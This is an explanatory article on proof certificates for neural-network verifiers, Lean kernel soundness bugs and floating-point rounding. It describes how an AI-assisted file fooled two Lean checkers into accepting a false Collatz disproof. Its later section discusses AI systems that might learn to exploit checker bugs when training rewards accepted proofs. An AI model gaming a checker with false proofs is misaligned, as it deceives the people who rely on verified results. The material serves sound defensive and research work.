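Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that uses exact arithmetic. It confirmed that none of them had a solution, taking less than 20 seconds for each. So all 113 answers were right, although 16 had faulty certificates. Trusting those 16 answers now requires trusting cvc5 as well, which is itself a large program. A solver that writes its own proofs would avoid this, because its proof could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

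### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker was part of Marabou, written in C++, and used rounded arithmetic. It was much smaller than the verifier, so there was less code to trust, but nobody had proved it correct, and rounding could cause errors in the checker as well as in the verifier.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, began rebuilding Marabou's C++ proof checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Programmers can prove theorems about the same Imandra code they run, so they don't need a separate model that might differ from it. Imandra also computes with exact numbers. The first version's proof of correctness was unfinished. It was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu certificates, though it checked each one they tried in less than 40 minutes.

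Desmartin, Isac and colleagues completed the main proof in 2025. Their theorem, stated in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, is that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The proof is by induction on the structure of the tree.

If some values satisfied all the constraints at a leaf, every equation would evaluate to exactly 0, and so would any weighted sum of them. But the checker accepted the leaf because one such sum has to be negative, so no such values exist. This argument uses only the easy half of Farkas's lemma. The other half, which says that a suitable vector always exists, matters for the verifier's search but not for the checker's soundness.

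At a split, the proof has to show that the two branches cover every case. The input to a ReLU is either at most 0 or at least 0, with 0 itself in both branches, so any solution to the question above the split is also a solution to at least one of the two questions below it.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the new Imandra checker on 276 certificates for a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between vehicles, and 180 for robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. They left out certificates larger than 5 megabytes. The Imandra checker and Marabou's own C++ checker both accepted all 456. Marabou took an average of 5.4 seconds to find an answer for the first group and 5.6 seconds for the second. The C++ checker took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds, and the Imandra checker took about 25 and 27 seconds. The Imandra checker was therefore slower than the original search, and hundreds or thousands of times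 slower than the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow. Better data structures might make the checker faster.

Anyone who relies on such a certificate still has to trust Imandra. The theorem also starts from the equations at the root of the tree, so it does not show that those equations describe the intended network or that the property is the right one. Nor does it cover lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues have written code to check lemmas but have not proved that code sound, and they turned lemmas off for the experiments. Without lemmas, the two-ReLU example needs a second split in the branch where x is at least 0, which makes three leaves instead of two. The increase is much greater for larger networks, and Desmartin and colleagues call lemmas key to handling them.

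### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou records every lemma it learns, even if the proof doesn't end up needing it. The resulting proofs can be so large that the verifier runs out of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to remove lemmas.

Their first method traces which lemmas each leaf depends on. The sum x + q − y in the earlier example uses only the upper bounds of x and q and the lower bound of y. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the leaf depends on that lemma and on any lemmas used to derive it. Marabou can delete any lemma that no leaf depends on.

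The other method uses slack. The contradiction only requires a negative sum, so if the sum is at most −2, weaker bounds may still be enough. In the example, the lemma q ≤ 0 is needed, because the best bound without it is q ≤ 1, and then x + q − y could be as large as 0.5. If the question were instead whether y can reach 2.5, the sum would be at most −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it. Both are negative, so Marabou could discard the lemma.

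Isac and colleagues tried this on six sets of networks. The table gives averages for the variant that accounts for how discarding one lemma might make others unnecessary. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Networks | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 | 53,100 | 66 s | 8.2 s |
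| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,600 | 51,500 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 49,200 | 11,500 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Wine classifier | 55,300 | 34,800 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,500 | 8,000 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,100 | 10,100 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Across the six sets, proofs shrank by 37% to 82% and checking time fell by 30% to 88%, while verification took up to 20% longer. For the digit classifier, checking the original proofs had taken an average of 1,633 seconds, compared with 1,278 seconds to find them.

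Using less memory also let Marabou answer more questions. With 16 gigabytes of memory and a five-hour limit, the old version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions and finished the other 123. With dependency tracing alone, Marabou never ran out of memory and finished 151. Adding the variant in the table lowered this to 140, even though it produced the smallest proofs.

Even after this reduction, an average ACAS Xu proof has about 53,000 vectors. A checker that has itself been proved sound can check the whole proof, but an engineer would learn very little about the network from reading it. The overall plan, splitting into cases until each one leads to a contradiction, is easy to understand but is the same for every network and property. A single leaf shows that one combination of ReLU states cannot produce the forbidden advice. Nothing in the tree describes what the network computes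 or why it treats an approaching aircraft correctly, and deleting unneeded lemmas just leaves fewer facts of the same kind.

### Why short certificates cannot be expected in general

A "yes" from Marabou always has a short certificate, namely the input that breaks the property. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the question. The corresponding class for "no" answers is coNP.

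The problem Marabou solves is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. If every "no" answer about a network had a short certificate, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, but few computer scientists expect them to be. Isac and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a method that produced short certificates for every "no" would settle the problem.

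For one of the competition's benchmarks, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated random logical formulas, each made of clauses over true-or-false variables, and translated each formula into a network with a single hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v ReLUs. The formula can be made true exactly when some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second output at most 0. So a short certificate that no such input exists would also be a short proof that the formula can never be true, and nobody knows how to write one for every such formula.

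This limit holds for every form of certificate, but only in the worst case. Many networks have short proofs, and some certificates are long only because of their format. One example is the claim that the network that adds up 50 absolute values cannot output 50.5. Until the search splits a pair of ReLUs, the linear program allows that pair to contribute up to 2 instead of 1. Nearly every pair therefore needs a split in every branch, and a tree that splits only on ReLUs has hundreds of trillions of leaves. The straight-line bounds described earlier prove the same claim with no splits. Marabou's certificates do not yet support such bounds, because each one would need its own proof. Isac and colleagues list adding that support as future work.

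### What verifiers can handle, and what they leave uncertified

The networks for which Marabou can produce proofs are small. For their 2025 experiments, Isac and colleagues used every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version could reasonably handle, and the largest network among them had 1,750 ReLUs. Verifiers that do not write certificates attempt much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks, including these:

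| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice suits the situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to an image do not change its label |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | Predictions stay close to the grid's physical limits |
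| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image do not change its label |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | The car in the image is at the requested distance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changing some pixels does not change the label |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large, but only five of their inputs vary, each within a small range. For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the guarantee covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

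A network can also be included in the competition without anyone having managed to verify it. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University illustrates the limits of verification in his description of a benchmark he proposed for 2026. He trained six image classifiers using methods meant to make them provably robust, then gave a leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test questions per network. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, including 14% of those for the hardest network. That network labeled 85% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove the label both correct and robust for only 60%. The proofs covered only tiny changes to the images, at most 2/255 of the brightness range for each pixel.

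The verifier Kaulen used, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In their 2025 survey, Cordeiro and colleagues list it as giving no proof certificates and Marabou as giving them. Marabou did not enter in 2026, and none of the eleven teams that did mentioned certificates in describing their 13 verifiers.

Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Certificates would be especially useful for a program written this way, because if a separate checker accepted the proof of a "holds" verdict, it would not matter how carefully anyone had read the verifier's code.

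Extending certificates to these verifiers requires proving that the straight lines are sound as well as the splits. Some verifiers now offer guarantees that hold only with some probability, and Komendantskaya expects certificates for those to require proof assistants with large libraries of probability theory. In the meantime, the competition tests verifiers on questions with known answers, so wrong answers are easy to spot. Half of Manino's 100 formulas, for example, can be made true and half cannot. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch verifiers that wrongly answer "holds".

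## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which had been open for nearly a century, and had used AI to help produce it. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate program that checks Lean proofs. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited programming errors in both checkers. The same method could have made them accept a proof that 0 = 1 or that a neural network never gives dangerous advice.

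The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has not found an exception.

Kumar's file looked like a complete proof. It had no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, according to Brossard's security advisory on the case, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026).

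### How two errors lined up

In Lean, every expression has a type, and every statement is a type. Proving a statement means building an expression of that type, and the kernel checks that the expression has that type. No expression should have the type False, because a proof of False can be used to prove any statement. Three days after Kumar's file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug.

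Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the two errors in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel's error concerned nested inductive types. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, could be a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because family trees appear inside another type, the list. For such definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for the list of trees. Some container types also carry a label, called a phantom parameter, that has no effect on their contents. The auxiliary type omitted this label, so the kernel never checked it, and a meaningless expression there could go undetected.

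Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust, did check the label. Its error concerned projections, which are expressions that pick out one component of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair. A projection names the kind of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's file had a bad projection in the place the kernel did not check, and nanoda checked that place but accepted the projection.

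The current version of nanoda would have rejected the file, which passed only a week-old version. Jeremy Chen had reported the projection error shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both errors surfaced in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

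De Moura insists that the fault was in the code and not in Lean's logic. The logic requires every argument to have the right type, even if nothing else depends on it, but the kernel failed to enforce this. A contradiction in the rules would have been much worse, because every correct checker would have accepted the false proof. Instead, Lean's developers only had to add the missing check. They pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the patched release to the same day.

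Only a program that sends a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, since Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad argument. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, the feature that lets users write such programs. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's stored proof files directly, and the de Bruijn criterion is meant to ensure that only the kernel has to be trusted.

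### What the search for more bugs found

This was Lean's second kernel bug in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), dated July 22, describes the other, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could also use that bug to prove False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

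Lean recommends a tool called comparator as a defense against cheating. The user writes down the statement to be proved. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves the user's statement. Comparator stops Hulin's bug but did not stop Kumar's.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting fixes, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) sorts by severity. Three fixed soundness bugs, one of which comparator would have missed if it used only the official kernel. A fourth fixed what may have been a soundness bug. The other two fixed mistakes that, as far as anyone knows, could not have led to a false theorem.

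Brossard pointed out that such bugs could matter outside mathematics, because the strictest levels of some security and avionics standards call for formal proofs. A malicious library could have given a project a false proof of any safety property. If anyone used Lean proofs to certify a system under these standards, they would need to recheck them with a repaired kernel. Most would presumably pass, because someone writing an honest proof has no reason to include a nonsensical expression where it affects nothing.

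### Does a second checker help?

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because fooling both took two separate errors. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was much less impressed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires Lean to build and store complete proofs, which take up a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

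Paulson's claim doesn't really conflict with de Moura's postmortem, which reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam's search found in the kernel. Paulson was writing on July 30, two days before de Moura published his report. Also, "detect" can mean either exposing an unknown bug or not sharing a known one. An AI found these bugs in the kernel, and nanoda turned out not to share them. So there may still be no case in which a second checker exposed a bug by giving a different result from the kernel on someone's proof.

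For someone deciding whether to run a second checker, though, it matters more whether that checker would reject a false proof that the first one accepts. Nanoda would have rejected a proof that exploited the bug comparator missed, so de Moura has the stronger argument on this point. His evidence has a gap, because those bugs came from a search of the official kernel. Kumar's file is the only known attack that worked on both checkers.

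The kernel's error also made it easier to fool both checkers. The kernel ignored the label, so an attacker could fill it with whatever the other checker, nanoda, mishandled, as the release note for Lean 4.32.2 warns. A single error in nanoda was enough, even one that did not resemble the kernel's.

More checkers don't help if they share the same mistakes. Lean4lean, a third checker, is written in Lean itself. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same bug. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing them, but they are not all independent of one another.

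Paulson's larger complaint is that Lean's kernel contains too much. In HOL Light and similar systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and users construct inductive types from them. A mistake in the construction makes a proof fail. In Lean, inductive types are part of the kernel, where a mistake can produce a false theorem. Paulson describes the difference with Bertrand Russell's phrase "theft over honest toil", and admits that constructing the types is like breaking rocks. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to people who care most about soundness.

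The history of Lean gives him some support. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in its entire release history. The Lean 4 kernel added several features for speed, which introduced bugs. Carneiro names three: arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and built-in projections. Kumar's file exploited errors in the last two, one in each checker.

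However, using a small kernel can mean having to trust other software for part of a proof. The Kepler group, for example, used Isabelle for its list of graphs because HOL Light's kernel was too slow.

### Proving the checker correct

Carneiro describes three defenses against bugs in a checker: testing it, writing an independent one, and proving it correct. Testing works poorly for soundness bugs because they tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of. Lean4lean began as an independent checker, and Carneiro has been working to prove it correct. That work had already exposed one soundness bug in the kernel, but the proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks finishing this part would have revealed the bug.

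Breitner did not want to wait, and *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how he first tried something close to Marabou's approach, in which the program justifies each answer separately. He had the AI model Claude modify nanoda to back up every step with a small proof in set theory. This would have shown little about the checker as a whole, but every proof it accepted would have been valid. The modified program eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

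His next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof about the program itself, so it does not need to justify each run. De Moura announced it in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, this means one can assign a set to every type so that each expression belongs to the set for its type. The set for False is empty, so it cannot contain a proof of False, and con-leche can never accept one.

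Unlike Marabou's verified checker, con-leche is fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The theorem describes con-leche as written, but the computer runs a compiled version, which may behave differently if Lean's compiler has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. If a bug in Lean's compiler made con-leche accept a false proof, Rust's compiler would be very unlikely to have a bug that made con-ron accept it too.

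Since October, users have been able to recheck a project with all of these programs using one command, `lake check --paranoid`.

| Checker | Written in | Relation to the others | Proof of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | The reference version | None |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Unfinished as of October |
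| con-leche | Lean | New design | Proved consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Translation of con-leche | Proved to follow con-leche's algorithm |

Breitner reports that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche. However, de Moura says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

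### What is left to trust

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that shows why the compiler matters. The bug affected a Lean function that extracts part of a string of text. According to its definition in Lean's logic, the function should return an empty string when asked to start at an extremely large position, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean has an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as true, so one could prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from that contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem can be proved from it in a few lines.

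The kernel was not at fault. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which signals that the proof trusts the compiler. But con-leche also runs as compiled code, and no such warning appears if the compiler miscompiles con-leche. Running con-ron as well makes this kind of failure much less likely. It does not help with processor errors, but repeating the check on a different machine would.

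The proof about con-leche also assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The strength of Lean's assumption is fairly well understood. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. The paper then shows that the two systems prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. That language can express the Collatz conjecture, as well as claims about every real-valued input to a ReLU network whose weights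 are fractions. For such claims, Lean's logic therefore adds no risk beyond that of the set theory. Most mathematicians would worry much more about a programming error than about an inconsistency in that set theory.

The most awkward dependency is that the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. People wanted a verified checker because they doubted that kernel, so this looks circular.

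Con-leche does not inherit every weakness of the official kernel, so using the kernel to check its consistency proof is not viciously circular. An undiscovered kernel bug would undermine con-leche only if con-leche had an error of its own and the bug had let an invalid proof of its consistency through. Someone who later wants to pass off a false theorem can search for a file that the kernel wrongly accepts, but cannot change the existing proof about con-leche. People can keep rechecking that single public proof with nanoda and future checkers. Having con-leche check its own proof would be much weaker evidence, since a broken checker might accept an invalid proof of its own consistency.

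This reduces what users have to trust but doesn't eliminate it. Previously they had to trust the official kernel on every new proof. Now they can rely on its check of one old proof, plus set theory, two compilers and the hardware. The old proof needs maintenance because Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner has to update con-leche and its proof to match. Some of that trust has to be re-established after each update.

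### Honest mistakes and deliberate search

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This need not imply anything about an AI system's motives. If training rewards a system whenever a checker accepts its output, an accepted false proof earns the same reward as a true one.

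If two checkers each mishandle one honest proof in a million and their errors are unrelated, both will mishandle the same honest proof about once in a trillion. That rate is irrelevant to someone searching for errors, who only has to find one in each checker and write a single file that triggers both. The chance of success depends on the searcher's skill and budget, and AI has made the skill easy to obtain. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura said in the discussion that Brossard quotes.

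So far the attacks seem to have come from people. Rute (2025) wrote in the Lean community's chat forum in December that AI had rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, but might do so more often in the future. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong essay, made a similar prediction about proofs of False as AI systems become more capable and have more incentive to cheat. A year after Rute's comment, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts designed to make an agent look sneaky.

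This is reassuring about how current agents behave when people ask them for proofs. It is weaker evidence about what agents could do, and de Moura's experience suggests they could do a lot. It also covers only what people have noticed. Kumar's file attracted attention because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have been sensational. Nobody would have much reason to closely examine a false proof that an image classifier tolerates slightly brighter photographs, because the result would be unsurprising.

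The evidence for network checkers comes almost entirely from honest use. Marabou's two checkers agreed on every certificate that Desmartin and colleagues tried, but Marabou had produced those certificates by trying to find real proofs. The comparison shows that ordinary mistakes rarely cause trouble. It says very little about certificates from an AI system trained to get them accepted, or about a supplier who can adjust a network's weights until a faulty checker approves it. (Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns mathematicians in the same spirit that AI-written Lean code needs extra tests before they rely on it.)

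Network checkers have the advantage that they can be far simpler than Lean's kernel. But Desmartin and colleagues had not proved their lemma-checking code sound, much as lean4lean's proof had not covered inductive types, and an attacker would probably start with the unproved code. For certificates from an untrusted source, it would make sense to use the verified checker even though it is slow, and to reject lemmas until someone proves the lemma-checking code sound.

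## Proofs about exact arithmetic and networks that round

A verifier usually proves that a property holds for a network that computes with exact numbers. The network people actually run uses numbers of 32 bits or fewer and rounds after almost every operation. The property can therefore fail in the running network even if the proof is correct and a sound checker has accepted it.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so the gaps between neighboring numbers grow with their size. Around 100 million, the gap is 8. As a result, 32-bit arithmetic gives

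(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 100,000,001 is not a 32-bit floating-point number, so it rounds to 100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. Exact arithmetic gives 1 for both lines.

Networks mostly compute long sums, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and sometimes the number of inputs the machine handles at once. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the standard file format for networks does not specify this order.

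Rounding can also break a property of a single function. SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), is a nonlinear function that some networks use where others use ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, Manino and colleagues found that it sometimes does:

| x | SoftSign(x) in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

For the larger input, the denominator should be 16.00000286. But 32-bit numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and the computer rounds the denominator up to 16.00000381. The rounded denominator has grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the fraction shrinks. The drop is tiny, but a proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing does not apply to the program.

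The program for the two-ReLU network from earlier outputs exactly |x|, because changing a sign, replacing a negative number with zero and adding zero never require rounding. A network with ordinary trained weights will have rounding errors.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which a verifier can be sound. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds always contain whatever the deployed network outputs. If the order of addition varies between runs, one input can have several possible outputs, and a practically sound verifier's bounds must contain them all.

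Even if a verifier does its own arithmetic exactly, its proof may not hold for a network that rounds. Marabou's verified checker uses exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors of its own, but its theorem is about a network that never rounds.

Szász and colleagues show that even interval arithmetic, which rounds outward at every step, can produce bounds that exclude a machine's actual output. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24), 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. If a verifier bounds the sum of 1, 1 and 16,777,216 by adding the small numbers first, it gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Both steps are exact, so no outward rounding occurs and the interval contains only the correct sum, 16,777,218. But a machine that starts with the large number computes 16,777,216 + 1, which rounds back to 16,777,216, and then loses the second 1 in the same way, so its output is outside the interval.

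Outward rounding covers only the errors that can occur in the order of operations the verifier used. If the machine uses the same order and the same number format, the interval always contains the machine's result, because at each step the machine's rounding falls between rounding down and rounding up. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Adding the largest number first gave the lowest total in the last example, but it doesn't always. For 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25, largest first gives 16,777,222 and smallest first gives 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. The straight-line bounds that most verifiers use do not help, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

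To test real verifiers, they altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behavior depended on the computing environment. The altered networks labeled 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. A practically sound verifier should have refused to certify any image as robust. They ran eight verifiers on 100 images, with these results:

| What the network's behavior depends on | Verifiers that certified no images | Verifiers that certified some |
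|---|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | None | All eight |
| Order of addition, easiest version | All eight | None |
| Order of addition, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest version | None | All eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wider than necessary. The hardest version did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, so the experiment produced no counterexample to its certificates. They argue that a verifier should still have caught it, since nobody can list every order in which a complicated system might do the arithmetic. This is reasonable if the certificate is supposed to be a proof about the deployed network, although the lack of observed failures makes that row of the table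 less alarming in practice.

Earlier attacks were narrower. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for images at the edge of what a verifier would certify. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited numerical errors inside the verifier.

### Verifying the code

The most direct fix is to verify the program instead of the idealized network. Manino and colleagues collected 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, each already known to be safe or unsafe, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers, which analyze every 32-bit operation, for up to 15 minutes of processor time per example.

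On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the examples, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, reported unsafe code as safe ten times. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. All of the study's authors help develop ESBMC, though they say they did not change it for the study. The tools did best on single layers. On networks from the verification competition, with 64 to 512 neurons, they solved an average of 3% of the examples in one group and none in the other.

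An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers because of a bug that nobody noticed until the first version of this benchmark came out. The 2025 version solved 231 examples and got ten wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that verifying a network in a fixed number format is NP-complete, the same as in exact arithmetic. The poor results therefore do not show that rounding makes the problem fundamentally harder. An earlier result had suggested that it does, but that result allowed specifications that refer to individual bits and treated the number format as part of the problem's input. The 2026 proof assumes that the network is a single function, so it does not cover a machine whose order of addition varies.

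### Leaving room for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the proof about the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. The method starts from the margin m, which is how far the winning label's score exceeds a rival's. For an exact network, one can compute a constant L that limits how quickly the margin changes as the input moves. The label therefore stays the same for every input within distance ε if, for each rival label,

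m > Lε

No such constant exists for the running network, because rounding can push the outputs for two inputs apart by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. Murray therefore requires

m > Lε + E₁ + E₂

where m is now the margin that the running network outputs, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance ε. Crossing from the running network to the exact one costs at most E₁, moving to a nearby input costs at most Lε, and crossing back costs at most E₂. If some margin is left, the running network gives the nearby input the same label.

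The allowances do not depend on the order of addition. For a sum of n terms, a standard result limits the rounding error to roughly n/16,777,216 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, this allows an error of about 36. The resulting range is very wide but contains both 0 and 1.

This deals with much of the problem that Szász and colleagues raised, but it still assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, which specialized hardware may not do. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but only for one fixed order of addition. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has proved correct.

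The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measured difference to tighten the allowances.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
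| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10's inputs are very large compared with the changes the certificate covers. The size of the network does not explain the difference, since the 62-class network has the same design and loses about one percentage point.

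Checking one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-time calculation of up to about three minutes per network. ERAN, an older toolkit that includes DeepPoly and DeepZ, did much worse in Murray's comparison. On four of five image tasks, it lost between 30% and 99% of its verified accuracy once it accounted for 32-bit rounding.

But neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation, because much specialized hardware for neural networks works best with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

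### Fixing the order of operations

Another option is to change the running system so that it is easier to reason about. Companies that serve language models have their own reason to do this, since users notice when the same prompt produces different answers. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause is varying load on the server. The server groups requests into batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the server splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, and used them to run an 8-billion-parameter model deterministically.

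Making inference deterministic slows it down. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead at about 34%. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, avoids this slowdown by letting results differ within a tolerance. It sets the tolerance partly from proven rounding bounds and partly from measured errors.

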